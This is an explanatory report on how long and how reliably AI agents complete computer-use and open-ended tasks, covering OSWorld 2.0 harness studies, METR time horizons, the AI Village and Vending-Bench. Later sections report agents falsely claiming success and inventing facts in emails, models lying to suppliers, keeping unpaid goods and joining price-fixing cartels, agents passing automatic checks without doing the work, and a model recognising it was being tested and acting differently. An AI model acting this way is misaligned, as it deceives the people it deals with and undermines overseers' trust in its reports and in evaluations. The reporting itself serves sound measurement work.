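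### What the harness contributes

Some of the gains come from the harness. Batching alone raised Opus 4.7's binary completion rate from 13.9% to 18.2% but hardly changed its partial score.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) kept the model fixed and gave it three roles. A manager keeps a list of the task's requirements and chooses the next piece of work, but has no access to the computer. An executor does that piece, starting with no memory of earlier attempts. An auditor checks the result and can look at the computer but not change anything. The manager marks a requirement as done only if the auditor has confirmed it, and the cycle can repeat up to 25 times.

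With this harness, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus went from three completed tasks (2.8%) to nine (8.3%) on OSWorld 2.0's binary measure. Its partial score rose from 21.5% to 35.2%, and it produced more than three times as much output. On a subset of 34 tasks, Opus 4.7 went from seven completed tasks (20.6%) to twelve (35.3%). (The paper's abstract gives 20.0% and 34.3%, which would fit the same counts out of 35.) The harness added about 15 points without a new model, compared with a gain of 11 points from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 on the full test.

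The new harness also gave the models command-line tools, which most of the original runs lacked, so the extra checking may not account for all of the improvement. Ma and colleagues made a better-matched comparison on WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that mix screen work with typed commands. They ran Qwen 3.7-Plus with the same underlying agent software, and it passed 51.8% of the tasks without the extra roles and 80.7% with them. In one task, the ordinary agent kept returning to a frozen dialog box for more than 400 steps. With the new harness, the manager recorded the failure and assigned the remaining work instead.

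On 17 game-related tasks from WeaveBench, the harness tripled Qwen's token use (tokens are the units of text a model reads and writes) but cut Opus 4.7's by a third, probably because the stronger model needed fewer repeated rounds. The harness also can't supply skills a model lacks. Qwen with the new harness still completed fewer OSWorld 2.0 tasks than Opus 4.7 did without it.

Google and Meta both ran their models in their own harnesses, so a line through the reported scores combines progress in the models with progress in the harnesses. The source of an improvement makes no difference to an employer, but it matters for a forecast because a developer can add an auditor to the harness only once.

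### Repetitive work

Processing a stack of receipts or marking a class's exams looks easier to automate than a visa application because every item follows the same procedure. *OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 tasks that take people about 50 to 200 steps. Each task has an opening phase, a series of similar items and a closing phase, such as emailing the finished claim.

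The best agent, GPT-5.4, filled in 68% of individual fields correctly and got 51% of items entirely right, but finished only 11.5% of tasks, compared with 82.6% for people. If errors on different items are independent, an agent has to get 95.6% of items right to finish 80% of five-item tasks, and 98.9% to finish 80% of twenty-item tasks. People got about 81% of items right, almost the same as their rate for whole tasks, presumably because someone who has understood how to enter one receipt enters the others the same way.

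GPT-5.4 often stopped too soon. In one insurance claim it entered two of the five supporting documents and moved on to the closing email. It left out the attachments, typed the subject into the address field and never sent the message. OpenAI has since released several newer models, so 11.5% is probably well below what the best agents can do now.

When Wu and colleagues added a coordinator that assigned items one at a time to fresh copies of a weaker agent based on GPT-5, the share of correct items fell from 25% to 16%. In one expense report, the fifth copy deleted receipts that earlier copies had uploaded, then looked for them in the wrong folder and gave up. The sixth copy had no information about this and continued from the damaged form. This coordinator moved to the next item when a copy reported that it had finished, whereas Ma and colleagues' manager waited for an independent check.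 That difference could explain why Ma and colleagues' harness improved results and this one worsened them, although the models and tasks also differed.

A single human demonstration helped much more. Wu and colleagues recorded a person doing a few items and showed the agent the relevant part of the recording at each step, which raised the share of items it completed correctly from 25% to 41%. In an office, someone who already does the job could record such a demonstration.

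### Other operating systems

Both OSWorld tests run on Linux. In November, Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) published results in *OS-Omni* for 300 tasks on Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. They describe the tasks as long, but people need only about 200 seconds on average, so the results are better evidence of how agents handle different systems than of how they handle hour-long work. The agents worked from screenshots alone.

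| Platform | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% | 95.8% |
| Web | 76.9% | 70.8% | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| Android | 72.6% | 81.3% | 77.1% | 66.7% |
| Windows | 78.4% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 39.6% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 18.8% |

All three models beat people on Linux, but the best of them was 25.6 points behind people on macOS and 33.5 points behind on iOS. With 48 tasks per platform, each score has a sampling error of about six or seven points, so gaps of this size are unlikely to be due to chance.

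The Windows column matters most for offices. GPT-6 Astra scored 23 points lower on Windows than on Linux, while people scored slightly higher. Epoch AI had doubted that testing on Linux instead of Windows makes much difference. The two platforms had different tasks, which Shen and colleagues matched for difficulty only by the number of steps a person needs. Even so, the gap appears in all three models and not in people, which suggests that Linux scores overstate how well agents can operate a Windows computer through the screen. Developers may have trained more on Linux, where the best-known tests run.

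Some failures resemble those on the longer tasks. In a simulated bank, an agent submitted the same transfer twice. In a travel task, an agent made five confirmed bookings, but one was a duplicate and a required booking was missing.

### Would larger models and more tokens be enough?

XLANG Lab argued from the June results that progress would depend more on agents that keep track of a task, notice changes and repair their own mistakes than on larger models and longer budgets. GPT-5.5 completed 13% of tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. Opus 4.8 produced about 50% more output than Opus 4.7, but its completion rate was only about two percentage points higher. At the top of the range, each additional percentage point took another 25,000 to 30,000 tokens per task.

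Later scores support the claim about tokens. In Snorkel AI's runs, Opus 5 scored 22.3%, 25.3%, 29.0%, 30.2% and 31.4% at its five effort settings, from lowest to highest, so the last two increases in effort added only 1.2 points each.

But newer models achieved more with less effort. Opus 5 on its lowest setting completed about as many tasks as Opus 4.8 on its highest. GPT-5.6 Sol completed about twice as many as GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra then scored seven points higher than Sol on the partial measure while taking about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. A forecast that extended the June cost curve would have been too pessimistic within a few months.

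These gains don't show whether larger models are enough, because the developers have not said how much came from size and how much from training agents to track and check their work. XLANG Lab also made the tasks public in June, so later models may have trained on similar ones. The harness experiments support the lab's view that independent checking helps.

The 17 tasks that take people longer than 163 minutes are the hardest test of the sceptical case, and the first models completed none of them. The newer leaderboard scores aren't broken down by task length, so even a model that completed 43 tasks could have completed only tasks from the 91 shorter ones.

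## Estimates of how long a task agents can finish

Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83% of the tasks on one computer-use test and 21% on another, but these scores don't show how large a task an employer could give it. A time horizon puts such results on a common scale. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, or another stated rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. The longest horizon on software tasks has since grown from about an hour to 27 hours. Horizons on computer-use tasks are much shorter, and there is less evidence for them.

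### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. All the tasks are scored automatically.

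The researchers first paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks against the clock. Over 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, and for 21 tasks without usable times the researchers estimated it. They then ran each model about eight times on every task and counted each run as a success or a failure. Finally, they fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

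log-odds of success = β × (log<sub>2</sub> *h* − log<sub>2</sub> *t*)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the log-odds of success are zero, so the model succeeds half the time. The log-odds fall by the slope β each time the task length doubles, so a larger β means that success drops more sharply with length.

On METR's software tasks, the slope β averages about 0.6. A model with that slope and a two-hour horizon would complete 86% of 15-minute tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

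A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. When work consists of many small, separate jobs, the relevant length is that of each job, not the total. Entering 200 receipts at three minutes each would count as a three-minute task done 200 times, even though it takes a clerk ten hours.

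The people whose times were used to measure task length were also new to each task. Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the code's maintainers on some repairs from METR's own software projects, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The agents' success rates matched those expected from the contractors' times but were lower than those expected from the maintainers' times. At that ratio, a one-hour horizon would cover only 3 to 12 minutes of an experienced colleague's work. The gap may be smaller in jobs that depend less on knowing a particular system, but an office worker who has handled the same accounts for years is more like a maintainer than a contractor.

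### The doubling time

For models released between 2019 and early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found horizons from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for its o3. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, which gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). The newest model, o3, was well above the line, so growth might already have sped up.

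In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the task set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the models. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Published | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
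| January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | Public models to November 2026 | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 10 times |

The seven-month and four-month doubling times cover different periods, although people often summarize this history as a fall from seven months to four and then to 3.6. The January update still found a doubling time of more than six months for the whole period since 2019, and the four-month figure applies only to models since 2023. The November figure lies between January's two estimates for recent models, so it is not evidence that growth accelerated again during 2026.

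The estimated growth rate of horizons depends heavily on the year the fit starts. The starting year would matter little if the rate were constant, so this suggests that growth sped up around 2023 or 2024. METR found that an exponential curve fits the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. That supports exponential growth, but it doesn't show that the rate has stayed the same.

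The choice of tasks also affects the estimated doubling time. For models since 2023, it was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones, with mostly the same models. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Fast exponential growth is well supported on software tasks, but plausible choices of tasks and starting year change the doubling time by a factor of two.

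### Why single horizons are less certain

Two tasks that take a person two hours can differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. If the two-hour tasks in a test set were unusually easy for models, every model's estimated horizon would rise, but the slope of the trend would stay about the same. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon.

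METR's estimates became much less certain as models approached the longest tasks in its test set. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 5.3 hours, with a 95% interval of about 2.8 to 12 hours. For its successor, Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, advises against taking the 12-hour figure literally. The test set has few very long tasks, and the times humans need for them are more often guesses. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more.

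*How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the measure, also counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could have trained on similar problems, perhaps without intending to raise its models' time horizon.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much METR's results depend on its figures for how long each task takes a human. METR's analysis treats these times as exact and ignores failed human attempts. Including the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that people often fail. A systematic error in the times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The paper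 did not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make the long tasks look too short and could change the doubling time.

At least 16% of recorded successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. An agent can sometimes satisfy an automatic check without doing the work. METR has people review suspicious runs and rescore them, but this gets harder as tasks get longer.

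### Harder tasks, and tasks that need judgment

In May 2026, METR added a warning that its task set could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. It also occasionally misread detailed instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and gave weight to the wrong information. Agents on *OSWorld 2.0* had similarly lost track of requirements.

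The November study added harder tasks whose answers a program can check. Kinniment and colleagues estimated that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on these tasks. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimization tasks.

The study also included tasks that can't be scored automatically. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

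The models had nevertheless improved at designing evaluations. METR rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the verdict that no design was useful, unless the bar is lower than the standard METR's staff would want for their own work. Two broad grades a year apart are not enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, who contributed to the study, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

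Developers can train a model on coding problems by rewarding it when a program confirms its answer. They have no similarly quick way to check whether a research direction is a good choice or whether a briefing note will help the manager who reads it. This could explain why the models' judgment trails their coding. OpenAI reported a similar gap that week, with its models doing worse on real tasks assigned by its employees than on METR's original tasks. But METR's original tasks were both easier to do and easier to check, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from each difference.

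Messy working conditions make tasks harder for agents even when the answer can be checked. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or a situation that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half. But success rates on messier and cleaner tasks had improved at similar speeds. Messiness may therefore delay the automation of a task without slowing the trend, at least within the range Kwa and colleagues tested.

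### Horizons for work through the screen

METR's software agents mostly write code and type commands, so their horizons don't directly apply to computer use. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons for other kinds of work from existing benchmarks.

Most of those benchmarks publish only an overall percentage for each model, and a single percentage can't determine both *h* and β. For these benchmarks, METR assumed β was 0.6, as on its software tasks. It then searched for the horizon at which the formula, averaged over the lengths of all the tasks, matched the model's actual score.

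If every OSWorld task takes two minutes, roughly the median, the horizon of OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent can be estimated from its score. That score, 38.1%, has log-odds of −0.49. Dividing by 0.6 gives −0.81, so the horizon is 0.81 doublings shorter than two minutes, or about 68 seconds. METR used the full spread of task lengths and divided the human times by 0.7236, the human success rate, to allow for tasks that people failed.

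The frontier horizons on software, mathematics contests and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Those on OSWorld and WebArena, a test of web browsing, were 40 to 100 times shorter and growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. The gap and the delay are the same result stated two ways, since a factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, which take just under two years at four months each.

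The rate for computer use could have been different, as it was for Tesla's self-driving software, which had a doubling time of about 20 months when METR measured it by a different method. But the evidence on computer use was weak. METR described its uncertainty about OSWorld as high. It had no scores for individual tasks, so it could not check whether longer tasks were harder for the agents. Length barely predicts success on some tests. On questions about videos, for example, models did almost as well with long videos as with short ones, and METR considered a time horizon an inappropriate measure there.

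The assumed slope can also distort the trend. On METR's software tasks, the shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of the full method, and usually within 25%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, the true slope (β) was much higher than the assumed 0.6, so the shortcut overstated how fast horizons grew.

With a fixed β, the horizon is only a rescaled score, and it doubles each time the score's log-odds rise by 0.6. The best OSWorld scores rose by about 0.14 in log-odds a month between April 2024 and May 2026, so the horizon doubled roughly every four months. That is close to the doubling time on software tasks, but it is calculated from the same few OSWorld scores and adds no evidence that progress is steady. *How to game the METR plot* makes a similar objection to METR's software horizons, suggesting that they may add little to plain accuracy.

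### A rough calculation for newer agents

The same shortcut can compare newer results from the short and long versions of OSWorld. The calculation below treats every task as having the median length, which is about two minutes in the original test and 96 minutes in OSWorld 2.0. For OSWorld 2.0, it uses binary completion. The three right-hand columns show how the horizon depends on β.

| Model and test | Score | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.8 |
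|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, OSWorld-Verified | 83.4% | 33 min | 13 min | 8 min |
| Opus 4.8, OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6% | 9 min | 20 min | 30 min |
| Opus 5, OSWorld 2.0, lower entry | 31.4% | 25 min | 39 min | 49 min |
| Opus 5, OSWorld 2.0, higher entry | 44.3% | 65 min | 74 min | 79 min |

At METR's usual slope, Opus 4.8 has a horizon of about 13 minutes on one test and 20 on the other. A single horizon of 15 to 20 minutes would roughly account for its scores of 83% and 21%, despite the gap between them. The two estimates would be identical at a slope (β) of 0.53, close to the 0.6 that METR found on software. That closeness is mildly reassuring, because METR had to borrow its slope from another kind of work.

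The agreement is partly luck, though. The calculation ignores the spread of task lengths, and that spread pulls average scores towards 50%. Allowing for it would probably raise the 13-minute estimate and lower the 20-minute one. METR's correction for human failures would also lengthen the first estimate to about 18 minutes. The two tests also measured human times differently.

The results by task length fit the formula less well. Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of OSWorld 2.0, which implies a horizon of 17 minutes. A model with that horizon should complete about 38% of half-hour tasks, but Opus 4.7 completed only 20% of the tasks that take people under 45 minutes. These shorter tasks must be hard for reasons other than length.

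The estimate of Opus 5's horizon depends mainly on which of its two leaderboard entries is right. The higher entry gives 74 minutes, nearly four times the horizon of Opus 4.8. The lower, safer entry gives 39 minutes, slightly less than double the horizon of Opus 4.8 after about three months. The sampling error on that smaller gain is about half a doubling, so the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to two doublings.

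Even a time horizon of 74 minutes would leave computer use well behind software. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a time horizon of about an hour on software tasks in February 2025, about 18 months before Opus 5's results on OSWorld 2.0. The lag may have shrunk a little from the two years METR estimated in 2025. But agents on OSWorld 2.0 can do some of the work by writing code, so part of the catching up may come from better coding rather than better use of the screen.

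### From half the time to nearly always

The same formula gives the horizon at success rates above 50%. A success rate of 80% has log-odds of 1.39. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.3, so the task has to be 2.3 doublings shorter, which makes the 80% horizon about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter for the models they tested. The gap can be larger. Metavert gives a more recent 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of an hour and a half, which is about eight times shorter.

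At 99%, the formula gives a horizon about 200 times shorter than the 50% one. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simpler model, which METR mentions in its comparison of domains. A long task consists of many steps, and the agent has to get through all of them. If its chance of failing is the same in every minute's worth of human work, then

probability of success = 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>

An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. The table applies both models to the 27 hours from METR's November study and the 39 minutes from the rough calculation for Opus 5.

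| Success rate | Software, logistic | Software, constant failure rate | Computer use, logistic | Computer use, constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 39 min | 39 min |
| 80% | 5.4 hours | 8.7 hours | 8 min | 13 min |
| 90% | 2.1 hours | 4.1 hours | 3 min | 6 min |
| 99% | 8 min | 23 min | 12 seconds | 34 seconds |

Ord's model predicts higher success rates than the logistic curve on short tasks and lower rates on long ones. For a task four times as long as the horizon, it predicts 6%, compared with 23% from the logistic curve.

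METR's published 80% horizons can't settle whether Ord's model or the logistic one is better, because METR reads them off the fitted logistic curve. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. METR looked at such runs for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every minute of every task carried the same risk of failure, nearly all of these tasks would have shown mixed results, so some tasks are evidently much riskier than others of the same length. Ord's reasoning could still hold within each task, with a different failure rate for each, and averaging across tasks would then produce a flatter curve like the logistic one.

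The GPT-5 result is more encouraging for employers than a 50% success rate suggests. An employer who knew which third of the tasks the agent always completes could delegate those and keep the rest. Identifying them would take repeated trials on the firm's own work, because task length alone doesn't show which tasks they are.

Nobody has measured a 99% horizon directly. METR explains that doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. If one task in 50 has a faulty scoring script, even a perfect agent can't reach 99%. The table's figures of 12 and 34 seconds are therefore extrapolations from an already rough estimate. An agent may do much better on a routine it has already shown it can handle.

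METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon. In the original study, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. If they continue to grow at the same rate, with the November doubling time of 3.6 months, agents would reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about eight months after reaching 50%. They would reach 99% about 22 months after reaching 50% under Ord's model, or 28 months under the logistic model.

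## Observation of agents pursuing open-ended goals for weeks

Researchers measure time horizons mostly on tasks with a definite end and an answer that a program can check. A lot of office work has neither. The AI Village, a project of the research group AI Digest, has given agents open-ended goals since April 2025 and shows their work to the public.

Each model has its own Linux computer, full internet access, a Google account and a place in a shared group chat. The Village's staff set a new goal every one to four weeks. Tekofsky reports that from April to December 2025, 19 models worked on 16 goals, each lasting 20 to 80 hours. At first, four agents ran for two hours every weekday, and by the end of the year 11 agents ran for about four hours.

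The agents also have a persistent memory. *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026), written by an outside observer of the project, describes how it works. After 40 actions, an agent selects what to keep and writes it to a memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent summarizes it and continues from the shorter version. An agent can therefore pursue one goal for weeks, but it relies mostly on its own notes for information from the previous week.

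While people could write in the chat, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park. After the staff closed the chat to humans, the agents sold $200 of merchandise, attracted 98 subscribers to a newsletter and recruited 39 people for an experiment they designed. The experiment was less successful than the number of recruits suggests, because it had no control condition.

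### Conduct in early and late 2025

The early agents often lost weeks to problems they had caused themselves. While planning the event, OpenAI's o3 referred to a contact list of 93 people that did not exist. The other agents accepted this, and each spent more than eight hours searching for the list. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could not list a single product in its shop for most of two weeks because it kept misclicking. It attributed the failures to the software and published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help".

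In August 2025, AI Village's staff asked seven agents to complete as many games as possible in a week. The agents completed none, according to AI Village's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*. o3 spent nearly all of its time looking for a spreadsheet that probably never existed. GPT-5, then newly released, played Minesweeper about as well as random clicking would have, and spent a day and a half of the five days making a scoresheet and trying to share it.

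Tekofsky found the models of late 2025 much steadier than earlier ones. Unlike o3, GPT-5.2 did not invent resources or get sidetracked by spreadsheets. Gemini 3 Pro kept working through setbacks without expressing distress, and Claude Opus 4.5 worked faster and more reliably than older Claude models. There were also some odd new failures, such as Gemini 3 Pro archiving every email at once when the goal was to empty an inbox.

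Along with the models, the goals changed between spring and winter, the agents ran for longer each day, and the staff added instructions after earlier mishaps. The staff also retired agents that could not use the tools or that disrupted the others, and eventually retired o3 for being disruptive. A group can look steadier after its most disruptive agent leaves, even if the other agents have not improved. GPT-5.2 joined only near the end of the year, so it had much less time to go wrong than o3, which joined in April.

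### Two models on the same goal

Two comparisons avoid most of these problems. In a chess tournament, Opus 4.5 played 15 matches while Claude Sonnet 3.7 played 8. When the agents built a digital museum about the Village's year, Opus 4.5 made 18 exhibits and Sonnet 3.7 made 8. In each case, both models had the same goal, kind of computer, general harness and fellow agents. A difference in goal or audience therefore can't explain the gap, whereas it could if one model had worked in April and the other in December.

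The comparisons are small. If each match were an independent event, two equally fast agents would be at least as far apart as 15 and 8 about one time in five. Pooling the two counts gives 33 against 16, which would happen by chance only about one time in fifty. But there was just one copy of each model, so a bad habit in Sonnet 3.7's notes could have slowed it on both goals. Some of the gap may also come from Opus being a more capable product line than Sonnet, rather than from the roughly nine months between the releases.

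Both counts measure pace, not quality. An agent that plays twice as many matches is faster at operating a chess website but may be no better at chess. The only checkmates in the tournament came from agents that used Stockfish, a chess program, to choose their moves.

These counts and the change in behavior are reasonable evidence that the later models were better at open-ended work, but two models are too few to establish a rate of improvement.

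### The charity goal, a year later

In spring 2026, the Village repeated its first goal with newer models and a similar number of hours. The newer agents raised $510, compared with the $1,984 that the 2025 agents had raised by AI Digest's count.

AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) attributes the drop in donations mainly to the audience. Most donations in 2025 came from people watching the agents, some of whom also prompted and helped them in the chat. In 2026 the chat was closed to humans. An AI-run fundraiser was also less novel by then, since many people were using agents at work.

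The newer agents produced more, making several websites, a promotional video and a quiz. But they had just spent a week on social networks built for AI agents, and they aimed most of their promotion at other agents. On one small blogging site, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

Money raised is a poor measure of skill because it depends on how many people see an appeal and how many of them choose to give, which the agents only partly controlled. A weaker agent that attracts a curious crowd can easily raise more than a stronger agent that doesn't, so the fall from $1,984 to $510 is not evidence that the models got worse.

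But the audience is only a partial excuse, because nobody told the agents to advertise to other AIs, which have little money to give, and choosing whom to ask is a large part of fundraising. AI Village treats it as obvious that the 2026 models are better fundraisers. The websites and the video show that they were more productive, but their judgment about where to spend the effort had quite possibly improved much less.

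### Memory, rumors and false reports

Several features of the Village make it hard to tell whether a failure comes from a model or from its history there. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had recorded in its memory that its misclicks were bugs, so it treated later misclicks as bugs too. The staff told it to assume the mistakes were its own, and it did better while that instruction stayed at the top of its notes. After the agent had condensed and rewritten the notes many times, the instruction was gone and the old behavior returned. Nobody knows whether a fresh copy of the same model would have developed the habit.

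A newer model, Gemini 3.1, had a similar problem in 2026. It made a note to avoid some discussion threads because the agents there kept repeating themselves. When it later condensed its memory, the note became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation".

The Village has since grown to 27 agents running for eight hours a day. AI Village's posts from July 2026 cover particular episodes, such as one in which the agents fine-tuned a leader for themselves, described in the headline as "a barking simpleton". Kozobarich's account from the same year describes recurring failures and doesn't score the models. The agents write handoff notes, onboarding guides and lists of lessons, then fail to consult them and learn the same lessons again. After enough summaries, a note such as "I verified before reporting" remains without any record of what the agent checked. Having more agents makes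 this worse, because others can build on the error.

The agents can also help one another. In a game-playing contest, agents announced which games they were winning, and others who switched to those games scored higher than they would have alone. But when the staff ran a single agent on some of the Village's goals, it was typically about as effective as the whole group, so the extra agents evidently added little, at least without somebody to divide up the work.

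The Village's harness is deliberately general, so an employer could get better results with a purpose-built setup. Grok 4 left because it could not format its tool requests correctly. Zhao and colleagues produced the same kind of failure in their tests by changing the action format.

Agents can falsely report success, which makes their own accounts an unreliable measure of progress. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 announced that it had won a game of Mahjong Solitaire, although it had not matched any tiles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summaries in AI Digest's public timeline, which names Opus 4.1 as that week's likely winner for finishing the game but warns that its summaries may be inaccurate. Opus 4 claimed to have completed 95 tests that it had designed, but it had done only a small part of the work for many of them.

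Some false claims reached outsiders. Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails promoting a benefits website and a game, and most of the emails contained invented claims, for example about partnerships with charities. Only dozens arrived, because the agents had made up the other addresses. The staff then searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent said it intended to fabricate something and then did so. The search could not catch falsehoods that agents produced without stating that intention, which seem to be more common.

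### Vending-Bench: one simulated year, one score

Simulating a business avoids the problem of the Village's changing audience. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices, restocks the machine and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The score is the year-end bank balance, averaged over at least five runs of 3,000 to 6,000 messages each. The test measures whether a model can keep working toward a goal over a long period. It reveals little about the model's skill with a screen, because the model acts through tools such as email and search.

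GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard in September 2026 with $15,515. The table shows successive models from four product lines, with data from the leaderboard and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Product line | Final balance, oldest model first |
|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-5.5 $7,524; GPT-5.6 Sol $9,619; GPT-6 Sol $14,428 |
| Claude Opus | 4.6 $8,018; 4.7 $10,937; 5 $11,182; 5.5 $9,235 |
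| Grok | 4.3 $35; 4.5 $3,887; 4.6 $9,047; 4.7 $10,537 |
| GLM | 5.2 $8,314; 5.3 $8,164 |

The GPT and Grok models improved with every release, but the Opus models have made no measurable progress since 4.7. Opus 5.5 earned $1,947 less than Opus 5, but Andon Labs gives an uncertainty of ±$2,094 for Opus 5 alone, so the decline could be due to chance. Opus 4.8 is missing from the table, but according to a post reproduced by the link collection Backlist, it did worse than 4.7, partly because it handled adversarial agents badly.

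Andon Labs fits a straight line through the record-setting models and gets a gain of $822 a month, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit). This is weaker evidence of a steady rate than the R² suggests, because a series of records can only go up, and the line leaves out Opus 5.5 and every other model that fell short of the record.

The line is also a weak guide to future scores. Epoch AI cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 in the year. If the record rose by $822 a month, it would reach that figure in a little under five years. But the record nearly doubled in seven months, from $8,018 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, as reported by the technology news site Futurism, to $15,515 for Astra in September. If it kept doubling at that pace, it would reach $63,000 in about 15 months. We can't tell from the scores which projection is more accurate,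 and nothing about the vending business suggests that either trend has to continue.

A higher balance doesn't always mean better work. Opus 5.5 lied to a new supplier about what its previous distributor had charged, understating the prices by about 21%. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for and lied to suppliers, which Andon Labs had not seen an earlier GPT model do. In a version of the test where models compete at one location, Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing cartels in all six of its games. Few employers would want this behavior, and a real supplier might stop delivering. Dishonesty isn't necessary for a high score, though, since Andon Labs found that Astra, which holds the record, never lied.

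Anthropic's Fable models produced the oddest results. Fable 5.1 made $5,422, less than half of what Opus 5 made, although it had completed more of the long office tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. Its successor, Fable 5.2, came 12th in November. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports Andon Labs' explanation that the model recognized the test and remembered details from the paper about it. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It also bargained weakly and placed small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts.

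Fable 5.2 was partly right, since the simulation does include dishonest suppliers and planned bankruptcies. Its low score may reflect how it behaves when it suspects a test more than how it would run a shop. If newer models recognize tests more often, flat or falling Vending-Bench scores could hide real improvement, and comparisons between model generations will become harder to interpret.

### Shops with real customers

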